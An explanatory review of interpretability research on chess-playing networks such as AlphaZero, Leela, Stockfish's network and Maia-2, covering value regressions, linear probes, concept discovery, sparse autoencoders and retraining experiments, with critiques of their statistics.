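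although positions with more of it tend to be better. Imbalance and material both depend on which pieces are on the board, so the slightly negative weight for imbalance in the preprint doesn't mean that AlphaZero dislikes having two bishops.

Threats may gain weight in a similar way. In the middle of an exchange, when the material count is misleading, Stockfish's threats term may favour the side about to recapture. A positive weight on threats would then partly correct the material count, so we couldn't infer from the size of the weight how AlphaZero judges threats in quiet positions.

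These problems also affect the order in which concepts appear to emerge. If at 32,000 steps AlphaZero began to compute a new feature correlated with king safety, threats and mobility, all three weights could rise at once. The curves show when the output starts to vary with these concepts, but not which of them the network has learned.

### The missing measure of fit

Neither the preprint, including its appendices, nor the text of the journal article gives an r² or an average error for the value regression. The preprint mentions a test set of 30,000 positions but gives no results from it. The confidence intervals show how much the weights vary between training runs and samples, not how well the regression fits. A model that explains 30 percent of the variance in *v* can have weights as precise as one that explains 90 percent.

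Because of this, we can't answer the main question with a number. In the journal article, McGrath and colleagues describe Stockfish's material term as "strongly indicative" of AlphaZero's value assessment. The weights support this in that material matters more than the other five terms. They don't show how often AlphaZero's value differs from what the six terms predict, or by how much.

We also can't tell whether the six concepts fit the value head's output better or worse as training goes on. At 16,000 steps, when material is the main concept, a material count might predict almost all of that output. Later, as the network learns features outside the list, the six concepts together might explain less of it, even while the weights for king safety and mobility rise. The fit could instead improve if AlphaZero's early evaluations are erratic and become more orderly. Published r² scores for each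 checkpoint would show which happens.

Even a high r² would need careful interpretation, because in a sample with many lopsided positions, material alone could produce it by identifying the side that is a rook or more ahead. A harder test would calculate r² only for positions with level material, where players need judgement most, and compare the six-term model with one that uses only piece counts. It would also help to know how well two AlphaZero training runs predict each other's values, since we shouldn't expect a list of concepts to explain the quirks of a single run.

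The r² of the probe for Stockfish's total score is no substitute, because that score may include things that AlphaZero's value head ignores.

### Piece values that depend on the position

There are good reasons to expect a simple sum to miss a lot. Tang and colleagues define the value of a piece *x* in a position *P* by removing it and seeing how an engine's evaluation changes:

value of *x* = *E*(*P*) − *E*(*P* without *x*)

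Here *E* is the evaluation of a recent Stockfish version, in centipawns. If *E* were a sum of fixed piece values, all the other pieces would cancel out and every bishop would be worth the same. Any variation in value between bishops of the same colour is therefore a departure from fixed weights.

The variation can be large. Tang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these values and compared its output for a black bishop on the same square, g7, in two positions. In one, white pawns block the bishop's diagonal, and the network values it at 453 centipawns. In the other, the bishop is active and supports an attack, and the network values it at 950. A simpler model that receives only the piece's type, colour and square has to give both bishops the same value, 539.

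The two training datasets each contained around 12 million piece values. For grandmaster games from 2023, the best model without the rest of the board had an average error of 78 centipawns on held-out games. Adding the board reduced this to 65, an improvement of 16 percent. For games by Magnus Carlsen, the error fell from 83 to 73. An error of two thirds of a pawn is still large, so even the better model misses much of what makes a piece valuable in a given position. The modest improvement therefore doesn't show that context hardly matters.

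These numbers don't apply directly to AlphaZero. Stockfish searched many moves ahead to produce the evaluations, whereas AlphaZero's value head evaluates a position without search. Removing a piece can also create a strange position. If a bishop was all that prevented checkmate, for example, the definition gives it an enormous value that mostly reflects the checkmate threat rather than a bishop's usual value.

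Still, AlphaZero's piece weights must be averages over many positions, and the averages can be stable even if the value of an individual piece varies a lot. The six-term regression captures some of this variation, because a blocked bishop lowers the mobility score. But it can't make the importance of one concept depend on another. An extra rook adds the same amount to the weighted sum whether the player's own king is safe or about to be checkmated. If AlphaZero treats these cases differently, the regression can only fit a compromise between them.

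### Concepts that go beyond human games

A value regression can only give weight to concepts that someone has listed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts without using a list. They distinguish static concepts, which are present in a single position, from dynamic ones, which appear over a sequence of moves. The six Stockfish terms are static, but the researchers wanted dynamic concepts that could explain a plan.

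They started from AlphaZero's tree search, which produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones. Let **z**ₜ⁺ be a layer's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and **z**ₜ⁻ the activations at the same depth in an inferior line. The researchers looked for a direction **u** with the smallest possible sum of absolute coefficients for which

**u** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **u** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every *t*.

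If the preferred line keeps making the pieces more active, **u** might represent piece activity. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros meets these conditions as written, so a working version needs a margin between the two sides. The researchers ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's preference between them might be arbitrary.

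To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used positions from its own games in which two versions, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They chose the layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmaster games. In the last of the twenty shared layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for the human games. The human games spanned slightly more directions at the input, 730 against 728, so greater variety in AlphaZero's positions doesn't explain the later difference. That difference is only about 5 percent, though, and the count gives equal weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot and those along which they barely vary.

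Most of the resulting vectors were of no use, and the researchers applied two filters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives the details:

- For teachability, they took an earlier checkpoint that agreed with AlphaZero's top move in fewer than 20 percent of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.
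- For novelty, they tried to reconstruct each vector from the main directions in the human games' activations, and then from those in AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 percent of the remainder.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates therefore survived. For those that did, training the earlier checkpoint for 50 passes over a small set of examples improved it as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play did. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less.

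Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each worked through a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and worked through a new set based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
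| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 percent. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If the concepts are independent, eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that minimum, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

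The study also had no comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for more surprising moves. They think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. They present the study only as a proof of concept.

One of the puzzles shows what a sum of concepts can miss. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. A few moves later, White gives up a queen for a bishop and a knight, and so loses three pawns' worth of material by the conventional values. White is better if the black pawn is on h6, because Black's king is then vulnerable, but is lost if the pawn is still on h7. Both positions have the same pieces, so the piece-count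 regression would have to predict the same value for each.

King safety might capture part of this difference, and the new concepts partly overlap with the old ones. The researchers found a positive link between this concept and the Stockfish term for space, as well as links to a concept for recapturing a piece. The grandmaster recognised the individual ideas but found their combination "not natural". AlphaZero may differ from human players less in its basic concepts than in when it applies them.

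The researchers looked for concepts in AlphaZero's last shared layer and policy head, and tested the grandmasters on their choice of moves. Their results support the view that AlphaZero has knowledge that is rare in human games, but they don't measure how much of the value head's variance depends on that knowledge.

### Motifs written by language models

If the six Stockfish terms leave out too much, an automated search might find a better list. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models propose motifs, which are yes/no rules about a position written as short computer programs. The researchers tested each proposal on 200,000 positions. Stockfish 18 rated the player to move 1.25 to 2.5 pawns ahead in half of them and 1.25 to 2.5 pawns behind in the other half.

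A motif was kept if it was true at least one percentage point more often in the winning positions. It was normally rejected if more than 70 percent of the winning positions where it was true also matched an existing motif. The second condition reduces the overlap that makes concept weights hard to interpret, but it doesn't remove all correlations.

The most useful motif was being ahead in material, which occurred in 61.5 percent of winning positions and 5.5 percent of losing ones. In the other 38.5 percent of winning positions, a strong engine evaluated the player to move as clearly better despite having no material lead. Some of these positions may come from the middle of an exchange, with a recapture available.

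Press and Golubev also used the motifs to predict Stockfish's scores. They drew many sets of ten motifs and fitted a linear model to each, with one weight per motif. They then checked how often each model scored the continuation that began with Stockfish's best move higher than one that began with a weaker move. Models whose motifs more reliably distinguished good from bad positions in new examples also matched Stockfish's ranking more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

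This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the motifs are better than the Stockfish 8 terms. The experiment compares sets of motifs with each other, and its target is Stockfish 18 rather than AlphaZero's value head. The models were fitted to positions where one side has a clear advantage, which leaves out the balanced positions that are hardest to judge. A yes/no motif discards information, because being two pawns ahead and being a queen ahead both count as "ahead in material". The motifs are also far from reliable. When each motif is scored by its lowest accuracy across three groups of new positions, the best language model's motifs average 29.6 percent.

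Comparing the Stockfish terms with the motifs would be straightforward for Leela, whose networks are public. Researchers could fit separate value regressions with the six Stockfish terms, the motifs, and both together, then calculate r² on held-out positions. If the combined regression did much better than the one with only the Stockfish terms, the motifs would be capturing something in the network's evaluation that those terms leave out.

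## Do Leela and other chess networks hold the same concepts?

Linear probes also recover many simple concepts from other chess networks, including networks that did not learn by self-play, and the conventional piece values reappear. Results for king safety are less consistent. The output of Stockfish's neural network matches the handwritten king safety term poorly, although the network seems to evaluate attacks on the king more accurately. Most of the evidence on Leela concerns its activations rather than its value head.

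The networks were trained in different ways, so comparing them helps separate what is particular to AlphaZero from what we should expect of any strong chess network. The networks Hammersborg and Strümke probed all learned by self-play. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) examines the network inside Stockfish 14.1. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues) probes a transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) probes Maia-2, which predicts the moves human players of a given strength would make.

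| Network | Learned from | Concepts | Simple model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 20 layers | Self-play | 93 Stockfish 8 terms, 116 others | Sparse linear probes | Accuracy usually levels off after layer 10 |
| Two small networks for 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards | Self-play | 4 yes/no concepts | Sparse linear probes | Material and threats readable on both boards, check only on the larger |
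| Leela T30, 20 layers | Self-play | 8 yes/no concepts | Sparse linear probes | Plots resemble AlphaZero's |
| Stockfish 14.1's network | Engine data | 13 handwritten terms, piece counts | Linear regression on the output, linear probes | r² of 0.497 for the output |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | Stockfish's evaluations | 6 themes labelled by experts | Three kinds of probe | Up to 86 percent accuracy, falling with depth |
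| Maia-2 | Human games | 172 yes/no concepts | Sparse linear probes | About 96 percent accuracy |

### Networks that learned by self-play

The closest replication uses Leela's T30 networks, an older family with almost the same architecture as AlphaZero. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke took 12 checkpoints from the public training run, close together at first and further apart later. They probed each of the 20 layers for eight yes/no concepts:

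- being in check
- having a checkmate available
- having more material than the opponent
- being able to capture the opponent's queen
- having one's own queen open to capture
- having doubled pawns (two on the same file)
- facing an opponent with doubled pawns
- having rooks of both sides on the same open file

They describe the results as strikingly similar to AlphaZero's, but they give the accuracies only in plots, so we can judge the agreement only by eye. We also can't align the two training runs, because the number of games between T30 checkpoints varies. The replication therefore doesn't test whether concepts also become readable at the equivalent of 32,000 AlphaZero steps. None of the eight concepts is one of Stockfish's numerical terms, so the replication doesn't test king safety, mobility or space either.

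In the T30 networks, being in check becomes readable first, followed quickly by the threats to both queens. Pawn concepts are more readable in the earlier layers. Several pawn concepts never became readable in AlphaZero, but these may not have included doubled pawns, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

On the small boards, by contrast, material came first, and check stayed hard to read in the 4 × 5 network. Hammersborg and Strümke used 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative positions per concept, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain this. The 6 × 6 network has residual connections and 64 filters per layer, while the 4 × 5 network has no residual connections and 32 filters per layer, so we can't attribute the difference in how they represent check to board size alone.

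The 6 × 6 network also differs from AlphaZero in that check and the threat to the opponent's queen become readable mainly in its first and last layers. In AlphaZero, concepts usually become steadily more readable up to the middle layers. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that check is readable near the output because it determines which moves are legal.

Mate threats are hard to compare across these studies. Both papers define a mate threat as "Checkmate is available", which suggests that the player to move can deliver it, but their figure captions describe a threat by the opponent. In the AlphaZero study, the threats were the opponent's. A network that chooses moves has different reasons to represent a mate it can deliver and a mate its opponent threatens.

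The self-play studies support the general finding that human concepts become easier to read from a network as it trains. The order in which the concepts appear seems to depend on the board and the network.

### Stockfish's neural network

Pálsson and Björnsson's study is the most useful comparison for AlphaZero's value regression because it reports how well the regression fits. Stockfish 14.1 still contained both the neural network and the handwritten formula. The researchers used both, without search, to evaluate each of 100,000 random positions from a dataset that Leela had generated.

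Stockfish's network is much shallower than AlphaZero's and has no policy head. It sends some values for pieces on particular squares almost directly to the output. One of eight small sub-networks, chosen by how many pieces remain, does the rest of the computation.

The researchers first regressed each evaluation on the differences in piece counts. Both sets of piece values came out close to the conventional ones, so the familiar values don't depend on AlphaZero or on self-play. The handwritten formula gave somewhat higher values than usual, especially for the queen, and the network gave somewhat lower ones. In both cases the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the board emptied, probably because a single extra pawn often decides an endgame. Squared error gave slightly lower piece values than absolute error, as McGrath and colleagues had also found.

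They then regressed both evaluations on the 13 handwritten terms. One of these, "winnable", lowers the score in endgames known to be hard to win. For the handwritten evaluation, r² was 0.999, as expected, because that score is almost exactly the sum of these terms. For the network, r² was 0.497, so by this measure a weighted sum of the terms misses about half of the variance in its evaluation.

To compare the terms' importance, Pálsson and Björnsson estimated Shapley values, which divide the r² among the concepts. In an invented example, material alone gives an r² of 0.40, king safety alone gives 0.10, and both together give 0.45. Material adds 0.40 if it enters the regression first and 0.35 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. King safety adds 0.10 or 0.05, which averages 0.075, and the two values add up to 0.45. This treats correlated concepts more fairly than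 a single set of weights does, because it splits their shared contribution between them.

| Term | Neural network | Handwritten formula |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sum of all 13 terms | 0.749 | 1.000 |

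Shapley values must add up to the r² of the full regression. Those for the handwritten formula do, but those for the network add up to 0.749 rather than 0.497. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which might come from a different sample or different settings. The handwritten terms may therefore explain about half of the variance in the network's evaluation or about three quarters of it, and in both cases a substantial part remains unexplained.

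We shouldn't apply either number to AlphaZero. Stockfish's score isn't capped at 1, so a few lopsided positions can have a large effect on a regression that minimises squared error. AlphaZero's tanh compresses the scores of those positions.

### King safety and threats in Stockfish

King safety contributes less than a quarter as much to the network's evaluation as to the handwritten one. The network might give little weight to the king's safety, or might measure it in another way.

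Pálsson and Björnsson favour the second explanation. They searched for positions in which the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage, and inspected those positions by hand. The handwritten formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. In two of their examples, the formula rated the attacker's position as better, mainly because of king safety, while the network rated the defender's as slightly better. They judged the network's evaluation to be correct.

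The threats term is similar. It contributes almost nothing to the regression, yet the network's evaluation accounted for forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote. In one position where White had a knight fork, the network favoured White but the handwritten formula did not. The formula would have needed a search to find the fork.

These examples show that the network can detect such threats, but not how often it does so. The researchers looked only at positions where the two evaluations strongly disagreed, so their selection excluded any position that both got wrong in the same way.

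Leela and AlphaZero could treat king safety in much the same way and still produce these results, which seem to conflict with the substantial weight that king safety gained in AlphaZero's value regression. That regression had six terms instead of 13, measured weights rather than contributions to r², and used human games, in which kings may be exposed more often than in Leela's games.

The study also bears on the idea that AlphaZero's network does a minimal form of look-ahead. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, McGrath and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's tactical ability to learning a value and a policy together. Stockfish's network detects similar tactics without learning a policy, so joint training can't be necessary to detect them.

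The researchers also fitted linear probes to the network's input and its first hidden layer, penalising squared coefficients instead of absolute ones. Every concept was more readable after the first layer than in the input, as in AlphaZero. The r² for winnable more than quadrupled, while the r² for space barely improved. Material was easy to read in every phase of the game, but king safety and threats were generally hard to read. Those low scores can't be due to a sparsity penalty, since these probes had none.

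### A transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations

Lomasov and colleagues studied the largest network in the table, an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its input is a text description of a position followed by a possible move. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six strategic themes: open files and diagonals, knight outposts, control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, and pawn advances on either side of the board.

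The positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, in which experts chose each position to illustrate a theme. The concepts probed in AlphaZero were instead defined by formulas that apply to every position. A position chosen to illustrate a knight outpost may also involve control of the centre, so some of the negative examples for a theme may contain it. A probe might therefore score well below 100 percent even if the network represented the theme perfectly.

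The most accurate probe used a sparse direction along which positions with the theme score higher than positions without it. Its accuracy reached 85.7 percent for pawn play in the centre and averaged 82 percent over the six themes. Accuracy was generally highest in layers 2 to 5 and fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. If we rescale these figures as McGrath and colleagues did, so that guessing scores 0, the best result is about 0.71 and the layer 15 results are between 0 and 0.3.

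In the later layers, all six themes fade in the transformer, but only a few concepts fade in AlphaZero. This may be partly because two of the three probes used on the transformer read only the token from which the network evaluates the given move, and by the late layers that token needs to hold little except the evaluation. The third probe read all the tokens and also showed a decline, but it was the least accurate of the three and its results were erratic.

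Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each theme. When the researchers fitted the probes on standard chess and tested them on these positions, the best method's average accuracy fell from 82 to 74 percent. The abstract gives the drop as 10 to 20 percent, but in the results table it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the theme and method.

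They interpret the drop as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of grasping the concepts, but the data don't support so strong a conclusion. The network plays Chess960 far worse than standard chess, so its activations are probably unusual in many ways, and a probe fitted on standard positions may fail even if the network still represents the theme. New probes fitted on Chess960 positions avoid this problem, and they were no more accurate. However, with 240 positions and five-fold cross-validation, each had at most 192 examples from which to fit 1,024 coefficients, so its accuracy was likely to be low even if the network represents the theme.

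### A network that imitates human players

Maia-2 provides a clearer test of whether a network must play well for probes to find human concepts in it. It takes a position and both players' ratings, and predicts the move a human with the rating of the player to move would choose, including mistakes. The 172 concepts probed include control of particular squares, king and queen safety, and tactical patterns. All are yes/no rules that a program can check, and many are much simpler than Stockfish's king safety score.

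Average probe accuracy was 96.0 percent after the first of Maia-2's two transformer blocks and 95.9 percent after the second. Two blocks are too few to show whether concepts fade over many layers.

Jiao and colleagues also compared Maia-2 at different player-rating settings. They selected positions in which raising the rating changes its predicted move from a blunder to the best move. In a test on such positions, Maia-2 chose the best move about 14 percent of the time for players rated below 1200 and 89 percent of the time for those rated 1800 to 1999. But a typical concept's probe accuracy varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across the 11 rating settings, and probes fitted at one setting also worked at the others.

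In AlphaZero, playing strength and readable concepts increased together during training. Maia-2 can represent a threat in readable form while predicting a move that ignores it, so readable concepts don't always come with strong play. Maia-2 also acquired its readable chess concepts by imitating people, which AlphaZero never did.

### Features found without a list of concepts

All of these probes look for concepts that the researchers supplied. Sparse autoencoders instead learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and express a layer's activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to.

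*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied this idea to a 10-layer convolutional Leela network. Each training example paired the activations for a starting position with those for a later position from either a preferred or an inferior line of play. The autoencoder separated features that the two lines shared from features that distinguished them, in the hope that the distinguishing features would represent plans. On average, it used 73 of its 2,048 features at a time and recovered 81 percent of the variance in the activations.

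Poupart found one feature that seems to respond to the protection of pieces and another that seems to respond to threats by rooks, though both are hand-picked examples. Other features responded to a single square or a single line of play, which suggests that the autoencoder had memorised parts of its data. In another check, a linear classifier used the distinguishing features to try to tell preferred lines from inferior ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.57, while guessing would give about 0.5. So the features contain little information that a linear model can use to identify the better plan.

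Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested their features more strictly. They decomposed every layer of BT4, one of Leela's transformers, and wrote an explicit chess rule for each feature they selected. Precision is the share of a feature's activations where the rule holds, and recall is the share of cases covered by the rule where the feature is active.

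| What the feature responds to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opposing piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A checkmate threat by the opposing queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| A predicted value above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| A predicted value below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Leela may still detect most checkmate threats despite the low recall, since several features may each cover some of them. The table also doesn't show how many of Leela's features match human concepts, because the researchers chose which ones to test. Still, the method avoids one weakness of probes, which is that researchers must choose a concept before they search the activations for it. Here, the features existed before anyone wrote the rules.

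There is little direct evidence about Leela's value head. The two value features, which are in the last layer, come closest, but they show when Leela's predicted value is high or low, not which concepts made it so. Sandmann and colleagues applied the Stockfish 8 terms to the moves Leela's policy head favours. They compared the value head with the policy head rather than with human concepts. None of these studies measures how much of the value head's output the Stockfish terms explain, and Stockfish's own network is too different from Leela's to provide an estimate.

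## Does an accurate probe show that the network uses the concept?

No, an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to predict the concept. The network's output may not depend on that information. When researchers retrained Stockfish's network without positions containing a given concept, the loss of playing strength was only moderately related to how well a linear probe could predict the concept. Probes predicted the bishop pair and the knight pair about equally well, but removing the bishop pair positions reduced playing strength about twice as much.

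### Readable, represented and used

A claim that a network "has" a concept can mean any of three things:

- The concept is readable: a probe can predict it from the activations.
- The network represents it: some activations track the concept itself, not just something that tends to accompany it.
- The output depends on it: changing those activations would change the evaluation or the choice of move.

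A probe can predict a concept even if the network doesn't represent it. For example, a probe for White's mobility score could rely on the phase of the game, because White usually has more pieces in the middlegame than in the endgame and so attacks more squares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the positions are middlegames with an average mobility of 100, half are endgames with an average of 40, and the standard deviation within each phase is 20. The total variance is 20² + 30² = 1,300, of which the phase accounts for 900. A probe that detected only the phase would reach an r² of 900/1,300, or 0.69, but couldn't tell an active middlegame position from a cramped one.

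Calculating r² separately for each phase would expose the problem, because r² would be zero in both. Testing the probe on new positions would not reveal it, because mobility falls in those endgames too. Subtracting Black's mobility from White's removes much of the effect of phase, and McGrath and colleagues focused on such differences. But the side with more pieces usually has more mobility, so a probe could still predict part of the difference from material.

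A network can also represent a concept that doesn't affect its output. For example, residual connections may carry a material count from layer 5 to layer 15 even though no later layer uses it.

### Why it is hard to change one concept alone

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and that they can't tell whether a probe has found a concept or a confounder (something else that varies with it). They also don't think there is an r² above which a concept is definitely present, although they find a sharp rise in r² during training more convincing than a gradual one.

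The usual way to deal with a confounder is to change one thing and keep everything else the same. Chess positions rarely allow this, as the paper's example of a pinned queen shows. Suppose a black rook attacks White's queen, and White's king stands directly behind the queen. The concept "the opponent can capture the queen" is true. We can make it false by moving the queen out of the rook's path, but then the rook gives check, so "in check" becomes true. Removing the rook avoids the check but changes material, mobility and threats. In either case, we can't attribute a change in the value output to the queen capture alone.

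Researchers can instead leave the position as it is and edit the activations that seem to encode the concept. This tests a slightly different question, which is what the network does with those activations. If we erase the sign that Black can capture the queen, the activations for the rook, its line of attack and the pin all remain. No real position produces this combination, so it never occurred in training. A large change in the output might mean that the concept matters, or only that the edited activations are unlike any the later layers were trained on. If the output stays the same, other activations may have supplied the missing information.

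### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Researchers who study language models ran into these problems earlier and developed two methods that later work on games has borrowed.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes one way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

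A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The random labels in the AlphaZero study were different for every position, so the probes had nothing to memorise.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Neither measure shows whether the network uses the information.

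Amnesic probing addresses that question by removing the information and watching what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, fitted a linear probe to the activations of BERT, another language model, and removed the direction **u** that the probe had found:

**z**′ = **z** − (**u** · **z**)**u**

where **u** has length 1. They then fitted a new probe to what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

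Removing information about the broad part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94 to 62 percent, while removing the same number of random directions as a control reduced it only to 90 percent. Probes could also detect the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for guessing, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property reduced BERT's accuracy.

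Removing a probe's direction once can leave the information in place, so the removal has to be repeated. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested small networks on tasks such as counting open brackets. After one probe's direction was removed, a newly fitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. If a network stores the material balance in two places, for example, deleting one copy may greatly harm the network's performance or not affect it, depending on which copy the later layers use. Neither result would show whether the network needs information about the material balance.

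Removing a concept can also remove other information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that probes are likely to use features that merely correlate with the concept. In chess, removing every direction that predicts material would probably also remove some of the network's information about who is winning. Elazar and colleagues checked for this problem by giving BERT the correct property back and retraining its output layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the drop.

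The penalty on a probe's coefficients turns out to matter too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that a probe with a penalty λ on squared coefficients, fitted to *n* examples, gives each principal direction of the activations the weight

covariance with the concept / (variance + λ/*n*).

When λ is zero, a probe can give an enormous weight to a direction along which the activations barely vary, based on a tiny covariance that may be due to chance. In the language model Llama-2-7B, an unpenalised probe predicted people's birth years more accurately than a penalised one. The researchers edited the activations along each probe's direction, copying in the value from a person born in another decade. Editing along the unpenalised probe's direction moved the model's answers no closer to that decade, while editing along the penalised probe's direction roughly halved the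 squared error.

This is mildly reassuring about the AlphaZero probes, all of which had a penalty. However, McGrath and colleagues penalised the absolute values of the probe's weights instead of their squares, and they chose the penalty strength that gave the best predictions. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the strength at which edits have the expected effect.

### Retraining Stockfish without a concept

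In chess, unlike in language, researchers can measure how much a concept matters to a network by having two versions of the network play each other. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) used this method in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* to test whether probe accuracy indicates a concept's importance.

They trained the neural network of Stockfish 15.1 from scratch, once on the full dataset and once for each of six concepts, leaving out every position that showed the concept. Pálsson explains in his thesis that the training program skipped these positions and filled each batch with others, so the batch size and other settings could stay the same. Even the most common concept appeared in less than 14 percent of the data.

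Each retrained network then played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths.

| Positions left out of training | Score against the regular network | Elo drop |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
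| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers made up the pawn pattern as a concept that shouldn't matter, and its Elo drop is indistinguishable from zero. The rest of the ranking closely matches chess books, in which a pair of bishops is worth much more than a pair of knights.

The retraining also changed the networks' evaluations in sensible ways. The researchers fitted piece values to each network's output, much as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero. The network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without queen advantages valued a queen about half a pawn less than usual.

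They then used a million positions from online games to fit three types of probe to the second layer: a linear probe, a set of decision trees and a small neural network. The table shows how closely three measures based on each probe correlated with the Elo drops.

| Probe | Accuracy on the regular network | Accuracy lost after retraining without the concept | Accuracy gained over an untrained network |
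|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The accuracy of a linear probe, the measure used in most chess studies, correlated with importance at 0.69. A neural-network probe combined with retraining raised the correlation to 0.92, and most of the improvement came from the retraining. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network didn't raise it.

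For the less important concepts, probes were about as accurate on the network that had never trained on them as on the regular network. A probe can therefore detect a concept in a network that had no examples of it to learn from, presumably by combining information the network holds for other reasons.

A linear probe can also miss information that is present. In a separate experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction became almost perfect during training, so the 32 numbers must have contained the location of White's queen. Yet a linear probe of those numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen. The neural-network probe followed the true trend more closely.

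With only six concepts, the correlations are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives 95 percent confidence intervals of about −0.3 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.69 and about 0.4 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92, so the data can't establish that one measure is better than the other. The contrast between the bishop and knight pairs doesn't depend on these correlations, but it rests on a 12-point Elo difference between two retrained networks, and a second training run might have given a somewhat different gap.

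The Elo drop is also an imperfect measure of a concept's importance. Leaving out positions in which only one side has a queen also removes many lopsided positions and unusual endgames, and the network may play worse without those. The researchers acknowledge that they may have removed other valuable concepts. The drop can also understate the concept's importance, because the network can learn much of what it needs from the remaining positions. A queen is worth about nine pawns, so a network that undervalues it by only half a pawn has still largely learned the concept.

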